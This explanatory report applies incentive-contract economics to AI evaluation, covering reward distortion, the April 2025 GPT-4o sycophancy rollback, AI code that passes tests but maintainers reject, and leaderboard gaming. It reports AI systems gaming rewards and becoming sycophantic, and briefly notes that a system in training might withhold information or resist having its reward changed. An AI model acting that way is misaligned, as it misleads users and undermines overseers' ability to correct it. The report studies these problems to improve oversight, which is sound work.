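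In the model, a worker chooses an effort *a*, which is also the probability of producing something worth 1 to the employer. Effort costs the worker *γa*², where *γ* is the effort-cost parameter. The employer can't prove to a court whether the work was valuable, so a contract can't tie pay to that value. The employer can instead pay a bonus *β* when a metric registers a success, which happens with probability *μa*, where *μ* averages 1. The worker knows *μ* before choosing *a*, but the employer doesn't know it.

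When a tester earns a bonus for each fault found in an AI system, *μ* is well above 1 if the system is fragile, because a little effort turns up many similar faults. It is close to 0 if the system is robust, because even careful and useful testing finds few faults.

The tester's best choice is an effort of *μβ*/2*γ*, while the effort that creates the most value is always 1/2*γ*. The tester therefore works too hard on fragile systems and not hard enough on robust ones. A larger bonus raises effort but also widens these swings, which are expensive because the cost of effort rises with its square. The best compromise is

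*β* = 1 / (1 + *v*),

where *v* is the variance of *μ*. The table compares this weight with a full weight of 1. Value means the worker's output minus the cost of effort, as a share of the most that anyone could achieve.

| *v* | An example of how *μ* might vary | Best weight | Value at best weight | Value at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
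| **1** | Almost 0 or 2, equally often | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| **3** | Almost 0 three times in four, otherwise 4 | 0.25 | 25% | −200% |

A strong incentive tied to a badly distorted metric can therefore be much worse than no incentive. Random variation in the metric doesn't cause this problem in this model. If the number of faults a tester finds varies by chance, but extra effort always raises it by the expected amount, then *v* is 0 and the metric should get full weight, at least for a worker who doesn't mind an unpredictable income.

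### Whether workers believe a promised bonus

The employer can also promise to pay a bonus *b* if a manager judges the work valuable. If the manager always judged correctly and workers trusted the promise, a bonus of 1 would produce the ideal effort without any metric. But no court can enforce the promise, so once the work is done the employer can save *b* by claiming it was poor.

Workers will believe the promise only if keeping it is worth more to the employer than breaking it. Baker and colleagues assume that an employer who breaks one promise will never be believed again and must fall back on the metric. The condition is

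(profit per period with the promise − profit per period with the metric alone) / discount rate ≥ *b*.

Dividing by the discount rate converts future profits into their value today. At 8%, a gain of 1 in every future period is worth 12.5. When the employer chooses the best metric bonus to go with the promise, the gain in profit is

*b*(2 − *b*) / 4*γ* × *v* / (1 + *v*).

Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a discount rate of 8% and a *γ* of 3. If *v* is 3, promising a bonus of 0.5 adds about 0.047 to profit per period, which is worth 0.59 today. Since that exceeds 0.5, the employer will pay. If *v* is 0.5, the same promise adds only 0.021 per period, worth 0.26, and the employer would gain by breaking it. When *v* is below 12/13, or about 0.92, workers can't believe even the smallest promise, because the employer does so well with the metric alone that it would give up little profit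 by losing their trust.

These are illustrative figures, not estimates from a real firm. They also include a wage of 0.02 that the worker could earn elsewhere. With them, the best credible combinations are:

| *v* | Metric bonus if used alone | Metric bonus with a promise | Promised bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| **3** | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
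| **6** | Not profitable | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| **No usable metric** | – | – | 0.69 |

In the first three rows, the metric and the manager's judgement are substitutes. As the metric gets worse, the employer relies less on it and can credibly promise more pay based on the manager's judgement.

When *v* is above 19/6, or about 3.2, however, a better metric strengthens the employer's promise. An employer that lost its workers' trust could no longer run the job at a profit and would have to close it, so a better metric makes the job more valuable without giving the employer an attractive fallback. That is why the credible bonus is slightly higher with a poor metric than with none. At a discount rate of 9%, no promise is credible without a metric, and no metric with a *v* above 19/6 is profitable without a promise. The employer can still use both together until *v* reaches about 10.3. If *v* is 5,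 for example, it can combine a promised bonus of 0.54 with a metric bonus of 0.08.

The model also predicts that firms will turn to metrics when their future looks worse, because they have less to lose by breaking promises. Baker and colleagues see this at IBM in the early 1990s. As its prospects declined, the company abandoned its policy of lifetime employment and began to measure and reward each business unit separately. They see the reinforcing pattern at O. M. Scott. After a leveraged buyout, its new owners introduced better financial metrics and also based half of top managers' bonuses on personal goals that superiors assessed. They chose these cases to illustrate the theory, and other explanations could also fit them.

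### Changing the weight after the fact

A manager can also leave the metric as it is and decide afterwards how much weight to give it. If the manager learns what *μ* was, the ideal weight is 1/*μ*. A tester would then earn 0.67 per report on a fragile system with a *μ* of 1.5 and 2 per report on a robust one with a *μ* of 0.5, and would have the right incentive on both.

Trust again limits what the employer can promise. The employer could guarantee a weight of 0.67 for every report and promise another 1.33 for those on robust systems, but with a discount rate of 8% and a *γ* of 3, workers could trust a promise of at most about 0.21. Baker and colleagues show that the employer should then raise the guaranteed weight and promise a smaller adjustment. The employer will keep that promise, though the incentive will be somewhat too strong on fragile systems and too weak on robust ones.

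Their main example of combining rules with discretion is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers had no base salary. About half their pay came from a fixed rate per item, and the rest was a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of their dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation. Because output counted towards both parts, a supervisor could use the rating to reduce the reward for a worker who had neglected everything else to produce a lot. Workers also signed what they made and corrected defects in their own time.

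The bonuses took half of the company's profits before tax, so it could have saved a lot of money by breaking its promise once. But doing so would have risked its productivity, which was more than twice the industry average. It also promised not to cut the rate for an item unless the technology changed significantly, because workers who expect a cut have a reason to hide how fast they can work.

Few employers' managers see everything that matters, however. Baker and colleagues also allow the manager's judgement to have a distortion of its own. If its variance is *u*, it is unrelated to the metric's distortion, and workers trust the employer, their assumptions imply that the best weights are

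judgement: *v* / (*u* + *v* + *uv*)

metric: *u* / (*u* + *v* + *uv*).

So the ratio of judgement's weight to the metric's weight should be *v* to *u*. If both variances are 1, each measure gets a weight of one-third, and together they achieve 67% of the possible value, compared with 50% for either alone. If *u* is 0.25 and *v* is still 1, judgement gets 0.67 and the metric 0.17. But if the manager's judgement is distorted in exactly the same way as the metric, adding it achieves nothing, as when a manager judges testers by how many faults they found and the metric already counts those faults.

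### How people game a manager's discretion

According to Prendergast's (1999) survey of research on incentives, employers still use discretion in complex jobs because it is hard to list everything the work requires, and rewarding only part of it draws effort away from the rest. But discretion also lets managers reward people they like. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance, tying wages to job titles and following bureaucratic procedures even when everyone can see the result is inefficient. Checking each manager's decisions more closely can backfire by encouraging people to tell their superiors what they want to hear.

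Managers may also avoid giving anyone a bad rating. If they raise all ratings by the same amount, reviewers still gain as much from improving as before, until the ratings reach the top of the scale. Squeezing ratings into a narrower range does more harm. If a manager thinks reviewers deserve scores from 2 to 8 but gives them scores from 5 to 7, a reviewer who improves gains only a third as much. The employer could triple the pay for each point, but that would also triple the reward for being a favourite.

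Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, identifies a problem that arises even when the manager is fair. Managers often judge a subordinate's report by comparing it with their own opinion, which gives the subordinate a reason to repeat that opinion. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a reviewer who tests it carefully is right 80% of the time, and the manager's independent impression is right 70% of the time. They will agree in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases, while a reviewer who guesses will agree with the manager in only 50%. A bonus for agreeing with the manager can therefore reward careful testing.

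But if reviewers find out what the manager thinks, they can earn the bonus every time by repeating it. The employer then gets the manager's 70% accuracy instead of the reviewer's 80%, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honest reports. Managers can reduce the problem by keeping their opinions to themselves until the reports are in, but testers may already guess from a launch date which answer the manager wants.

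Baker and colleagues suggest having several people evaluate each worker, as universities do when they decide on tenure. If the evaluators have different biases, the worker can't easily please them all. Keeping the evaluators' identities secret also helps.

### Field trials of managers' discretion

An experiment in China supports the advice about secrecy. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,785 graduates on two-year contracts with rural township governments. Each graduate had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one whose assessment would count towards a permanent job. Some graduates knew from the start which supervisor it was, while others found out only at the end of the year. The researchers did not tell the supervisors which of them had been chosen.

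When graduates knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them more highly than the other did. Choosing one supervisor as the evaluator instead of the other raised that supervisor's ratings relative to the other's by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. This implies that evaluators rated graduates about 0.16 points higher than their colleagues did. When graduates didn't know who would evaluate them, there was no significant difference.

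This is partly because graduates put more effort into the evaluator's tasks. The researchers also found signs of flattery and personal favours, but couldn't observe these directly. Keeping the evaluator's identity secret improved the graduates' work. Their colleagues, whose opinions did not affect the decision, rated them 0.22 points higher, and their monthly pay rose by 2.3% because they earned larger performance bonuses.

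Those colleagues also gave generous ratings. On average, 71% of them placed the graduate they were assessing in the top 10% of the organisation. Competitive recruitment might explain some of this, but an employer that took such ratings at face value would learn little about who needed to improve.

Brown and Andrabi (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, compared managers' discretion with a metric. They randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to give teachers one of three raises: a flat 5%, up to 10% based on their manager's rating, or up to 10% based on their pupils' test results. In the last two schemes, the raise depended on a teacher's rank within the school, so a manager couldn't give everyone the maximum.

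Both performance schemes raised test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the flat raise, even though managers weren't rating teachers on test scores alone. But teachers in the test-score scheme spent 0.76 minutes of each 20-minute observation preparing pupils for tests, up from 0.14 with the flat raise. They also lectured more and disciplined pupils more harshly. Pupils' social and emotional development was 0.05 standard deviations better under managers' ratings than under the test-score scheme, but this difference was only marginally significant. The clearest difference was that pupils in the test-score scheme were less happy with their school.

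Teachers were no more likely to complain of favouritism under managers' ratings than under the metric. But these managers knew the work well. They observed each teacher's lessons almost five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do. The ratings also had no detectable effect in schools with the worst 20% of managers. An employer of AI reviewers should therefore be cautious about giving discretion to managers who see only a dashboard of completed tasks, because they know little that the metric doesn't already show.

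### Distorted rewards in AI training

The reward used to train an AI system is also a metric, and it can misdirect the system in similar ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward to an *incomplete contract*, which doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, courts can't verify some facts, and some questions are expected to be settled later. Developers leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets to collect points instead of finishing the race.

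Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson from economics as Baker and colleagues do. A developer may need to weaken the reward for something it can measure well to protect something it can't. If a self-driving car earns a large reward for arriving quickly and only an unreliable one for being considerate to other drivers, making the first reward more precise could make it drive worse.

Contracts between people work despite being incomplete because law and custom fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. A reviewer who marks the robot down for breaking the vase supplies the missing term, somewhat as a court would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a lasting solution will require AI systems that can consult these outside norms themselves.

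Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict where a system will neglect its task. They calculate a *distortion index* for each quality that people want:

index = *λ* × (weight in the reward / weight people want) + (1 − *λ*).

Here *λ* is the extent to which the reward, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the system's behaviour. A quality left out of the reward has an index of 1 − *λ*. Suppose a chatbot has a *λ* of 0.5 and should give equal weight to pleasing users, being accurate and avoiding long-term harm. If its reward gives pleasing users 1.5 times the right weight, accuracy 0.6 times the right weight and avoiding long-term harm no weight, the indices are 1.25, 0.8 and 0.5. Under one simple assumption about how effort improves quality, the chatbot will devote 64% of its effort to pleasing users, 26% to accuracy and 10% to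 avoiding harm.

Wang and Huang say that developers can compute the index before release because they can inspect the reward model. But developers can see only the weights in the reward this way, so people still have to judge what the weights should be, and somebody has to think of a missing quality before anyone can calculate its index. Their proof that distortion is inevitable also assumes that the reward has some influence of its own and that work on one quality doesn't improve another. If checking facts also prevented harm, for example, rewarding accuracy would protect users from harm even if preventing harm weren't part of the reward.

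*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a rule for AI training that resembles 1/(1 + *v*). The rule uses the correlation *r* between the reward and the true goal in the system's original behaviour. The developer should make the penalty for moving away from that behaviour proportional to √(1 − *r*²), so that it grows as the correlation weakens. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5.

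They tested such penalties in simulations. The table shows scores on the true goal, with higher numbers being better:

| | Original behaviour | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic control (thousands)** | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| **Insulin dosing (thousands)** | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| **Chatbot** | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In the traffic simulation, the reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move faster. The penalties prevented such failures, but the researchers picked each penalty's best strength by looking at the true score, which a real developer can't see. In the chatbot test, the true score came from a larger reward model, not from people.

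A developer could estimate the correlation by having careful reviewers score a sample of the original model's answers. This may be a better use of scarce expert time than adjusting individual rewards, since one estimate can guide a whole training run. But the reviewers' scores must be close to the true goal, or the correlation will measure only how well the reward matches their mistakes.

Giving judgement more weight is sometimes better. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2. With a penalty of strength 1 for departing from the model's old habit, using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers only to 23%, while exaggerating them to 0 and 3 raises it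 to 69%. Exaggeration helps here because the reward correctly reflects what the user wants and the penalty preserves the old habit. If the reward were wrong, exaggeration would magnify the error, so Wang and colleagues limit the size of the reward.

### Who has to trust the developer

The problem of broken promises mostly disappears when a developer trains a model. The training algorithm responds to the rewards the developer actually applies, so training doesn't depend on the model's beliefs about future rewards. The 12/13 threshold therefore doesn't apply, and judgement can help even when the metric is good. The developer can also fully correct the metric's weight. For example, if reviewers find that thumbs-up votes respond twice as strongly as they should to the chatbot's efforts in emotional conversations, the developer can halve their weight there.

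The quality of reviewers' judgement then limits how much it can improve the metric. Reviewers must recognise the distortion, and training will exploit any errors they make in correcting it. Reviewers may also share the bias that causes the distortion. If they and users both like confident, agreeable answers, adding reviewers' scores to users' votes will help less than the formula for unrelated distortions suggests.

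AISI also notes that, unlike in ordinary economics, a developer can change an AI system's goals in response to what it has done. But a system that knows it is in training may try to avoid being changed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly warn that an advanced system might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward. A developer that relies on the system's reports to decide on adjustments would then face some of the strategic behaviour that managers face from staff.

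Promises can also matter once an AI agent is at work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent can act on it, and proposes measuring the agent's response instead of assuming it. In the experiments in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents built on language models broke agreements when it suited them. With such agents, it matters whether the agent will keep its word as well as whether the employer can.

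The people who review AI systems have to trust the developer. Suppose a company promises to reward testers for reporting serious problems, even if a report delays a launch. It will be most tempted to break that promise just before a valuable launch, when it can easily call the report exaggerated. Testers will also remember how it treated earlier warnings, such as those OpenAI's testers gave before the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Contract raters have even less reason to believe the promise if the company might drop their project next month, because it expects little future benefit from their trust. For them, a modest guaranteed payment for every documented problem may be a stronger incentive than a large discretionary bonus.

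## Acting when reviewers and metrics disagree

In April 2025, a new version of ChatGPT did well on OpenAI's metrics, but some of the company's testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI followed the metrics, released the update and withdrew it within days. A developer could avoid this mistake by letting testers block a release, but it would then face delays whenever the testers were wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

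The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its usual checks did not reveal the problem. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Management launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

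*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, users were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which staff called HH, and daily return had become an important measure for the company. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and flattering users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified a specific fault, which is a much stronger reason to delay a launch than a vague feeling. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results.

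OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The version it restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

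### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It said it would act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy and explain its updates better.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025) pointed out that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. It also asked who had approved the April update and what standard the update had to meet.

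In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health, and in August 2026 it released safety results with an incremental update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model. These measures partly keep the promises about testing and communication. But the evaluations are metrics too, so they don't show what the company would do if a model passed them all and its testers still objected.

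OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a closer case from that year, in which the company paused internal access to a model after monitored use revealed unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed. But staff had seen specific failures by then, and the decision did not concern a public launch. There appears to be no public case of OpenAI holding back a launch because of testers' unease alone. The lack of one is weak evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise, because a company has little reason to announce a delay.

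The commercial pressure has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was willing to disappoint these users, but by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

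### How much weight a tester's warning deserves

The testers were right about HH, but this one case can't show how often testers raise false alarms or how many bad updates they catch. People outside OpenAI know about the warning only because the launch failed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had felt uneasy about most of them and the ones besides HH had turned out fine, their unease about HH would have deserved much less weight. It also isn't public whether testers objected to the March version, and if they didn't, they missed a sycophantic model.

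A developer that knew these rates could calculate when to act. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose 5% of the updates that pass all the metrics are harmful, and testers flag 60% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they will flag 30 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged update therefore has a 30 / 125 = 24% chance of being harmful. Blocking it pays if

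chance of harm × cost of a harmful release > chance of no harm × cost of a needless delay.

With a 24% chance of harm, the developer should block the update if a harmful release would cost more than 0.76 / 0.24, or about three times, as much as a needless delay. It may therefore be right to act on warnings that are wrong three times out of four. The answer depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

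| Harmless updates that testers flag | Chance that a flagged update is harmful | Blocking pays if harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 61% | 0.6 times a needless delay |
| **10%** | 24% | 3 times |
| **30%** | 10% | 10 times |
| **60%** | 5% | 19 times |

In the last row, testers flag harmless updates as often as harmful ones, so a flag gives no information about harm. A flag also means a lower chance of harm when the metrics are better at catching harmful updates. If only 1% of the updates that passed the metrics were harmful, a flag at the original rates would mean a 6% chance of harm, and blocking would be worthwhile only if harm were more than about 17 times as bad as a delay.

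The developer can also investigate before deciding. Suppose it builds a test for the fault that worries the testers, and 80% of harmful updates fail it, compared with 5% of harmless ones. If a flagged update fails the test, its chance of being harmful rises from 24% to 83%. If it passes, the chance falls to 6%. OpenAI could have done this in April 2025, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

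Measuring the testers' error rates from launches alone would take too long. If a developer released five major updates a year and 5% were harmful, it would see one harmful update every four years on average. But engineers produce many candidate versions for each update, and testers could judge more of these. The developer could also train some sycophantic versions and mix them in, as employers do with sentinel tasks. If testers flagged 10 of 100 harmless versions, the true false-alarm rate would probably be between about 6% and 17%. That is precise enough to be useful, though judging 100 versions would take expert testers a lot of time.

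### When code passes its tests but maintainers reject it

In programming, people and metrics disagree often enough for researchers to count the errors on both sides. The evaluation group METR did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents try to fix real problems in open-source software and automated tests check the results. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

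The reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the original problem, although the tests were supposed to check that.

To measure the inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although on average they rated them 90% of the way to acceptable. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error don't include that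 uncertainty. When it is included, the gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 29 points, which is still large.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers should be freer to overrule a pass than a failure.

A maintainer's objection is also much more informative than the testers' flags in the earlier example. Suppose half of the changes that pass the tests are bad, and maintainers reject all the bad ones and 32% of the good ones. A rejected change then has a 76% chance of being bad. The maintainers raise false alarms three times as often as the hypothetical testers, but bad changes are ten times as common as harmful updates. A wrong rejection does little harm if the programmer can revise the change and submit it again.

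METR gave its agents no chance to revise their work, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest models it tested dated from 2025. In an earlier comparison, METR tested one model on 18 tasks, with its own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much larger, with accepted human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

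### Turning maintainers' judgement into a metric

If reviewers keep overruling a metric for the same reasons, the developer can add those reasons to the metric. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that does this. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would stop them from accepting a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero.

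One task required a single function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the other lines directly. The output was right, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sent its messages, the longer warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer had classed this as a blocking fault.

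Before anyone relied on the metric, each author had to write down the reason for every criterion and then try to get a good score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. They also wrote a valid solution that differed from the standard one, to check that the criteria didn't reject it. AI systems grade some criteria, such as readability, so part of the metric still depends on judgement.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the company that makes the coding agent Devin, raised the standard in October 2026. The new version has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code, for example, a thorough agent should notice that the same bug exists in a similar part and fix both. The tasks also became larger, so the lower scores don't come from the stricter criteria alone:

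| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| **SWE-2 (Cognition's own model)** | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 47.6% | 28.6% |

Cognition has an interest in how its own model, SWE-2, ranks, but the new version moved it from third to sixth of the eight models compared.

Writing the benchmark also exposed mistakes by maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and audits often found subtle faults in the accepted changes. In one case, an AI auditor found a security vulnerability that the project's reviewers had missed. Maintainers' past decisions are therefore a good starting point for a metric, but somebody still has to check them.

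### When people's votes are the metric

On a leaderboard based on votes, the score that developers try to raise is a measure of human judgement. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. It calculates scores from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many private versions of their models and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these developers and had entered its own models.

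Choosing the highest of many scores favours lucky ones. The researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. With those margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. A 21-point lead implies winning about 53% of votes against the lower-scoring model, a small advantage that can still change a model's rank.

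The size of the effect in practice is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues put the gain from 10 versions at about 100 points, but in another they put the gain from 20 at about 50. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these simulations used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of the leaderboard.

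Collecting new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the model caters to voters' tastes. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a Llama 4 chatbot optimised for the leaderboard, and the ordinary version did significantly worse. Singh and colleagues also trained models with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI system judged that benchmark, so the result doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the model trained on Arena data.

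Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares the researchers' recommendations with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Publish the score of every version tested** | Developers get the results for unreleased versions privately and can withdraw a version during testing |
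| **Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time** | Developers can test several versions, with no fixed limit |
| **Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models** | No such requirement |
| **Show models more often when their scores are uncertain** | Models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| **List the models removed** | Arena keeps a public list |

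Arena also marks the score of any model that was in private testing as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. In 2025, it planned to do this only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. If a developer publishes a score before the model's full release, it must confirm in writing that the scored and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules address lucky scores and switched models, but a developer can still train a model to please voters and then release it.

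Developers should sometimes trust an objective check over people's judgement. If a new version of a model wins more votes but gets more factual questions wrong, the developer has good reason to suspect that voters are rewarding style. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal had the same weakness.

### Recording and scoring overrides

Anyone who overrules a metric or a tester, including a manager who launches a model despite a warning, should give a written reason that somebody else can check. A complaint that "the model feels off" is worth investigating, but a specific one, such as "it praises bad business plans", also gives the developer something to test. Testers should attach the conversations that worried them and estimate the probability of harm. If OpenAI had required its managers to explain in writing why users' approval outweighed the testers' concern, they might have noticed that flattery could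 explain both.

Testers have to record their concerns before they know the results. If they have seen a successful A/B test, they may talk themselves out of their doubts, and after a failed launch they may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. A dated report could have settled whether anyone at OpenAI formally warned of sycophancy. Developers should also decide in advance which results would change their decision, and record how many versions they test, so that they can't pick a lucky score unnoticed.

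Someone other than the person who made the override should later score it against what happened. The developer also needs to score the updates that nobody flagged, because otherwise it will learn about false alarms but not about missed problems. An update that never reaches users is harder to score, but the developer can run more thorough tests on it, or mix it with other versions and give them to new testers who don't know which one was blocked.

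A short record can be misleading. In the illustrative example, where 24% of flagged updates are harmful, there is a 25% chance that none of the first five flags will be justified and a 6% chance that none of the first ten will be. A manager who stopped listening after five false alarms would often ignore useful testers. The developer should instead compare testers' probability estimates with the results over many candidate versions. A tester is doing the job well if about a quarter of the versions they give a one-in-four chance of harm turn out to be harmful.

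## Checking code and agents' actions at high volume

People who check AI-written code or approve an agent's commands usually face a queue, so they have less time to follow up a vague suspicion than a tester who has a week with one candidate model. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer has almost ten minutes per decision if there are 50 to make, but less than one minute if there are 500. Most items are fine, and approving one takes a click, while rejecting it means finding a reason and holding up the work. Approval can therefore become the default even if nobody chose it as a policy.

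### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of code changes they completed, using AI. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer.

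| Share of changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by at least one person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Reviewed by an AI system** | about 19% | about 84% |
| **Received a written comment from a human reviewer** | about 39% | about 21% |
| **Approved by a person without comment** | about 50% | about 50% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares suggest that people commented on roughly two-thirds more changes than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, so these records don't measure how closely anyone looked.

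The company's average delays fell because more changes went through without human comments, not because people read faster. Among changes that did receive human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion before the surge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they were probably just busier. AI review may have caught as much as people used to, or the human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching much. There may also have been harm that these measures miss, such as code that is hard to maintain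 or faults that users discover months later. The study's data don't show which of these explanations is right, and they come from one company with unlimited AI budgets.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in review in open-source projects for AI research and development. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had on all changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on changes with no trace of AI use. Part of the decline may be because AI systems tend to write more lines for the same job. But the decline on these other changes suggests that reviewers had less attention for all changes, or that much AI use left no trace.

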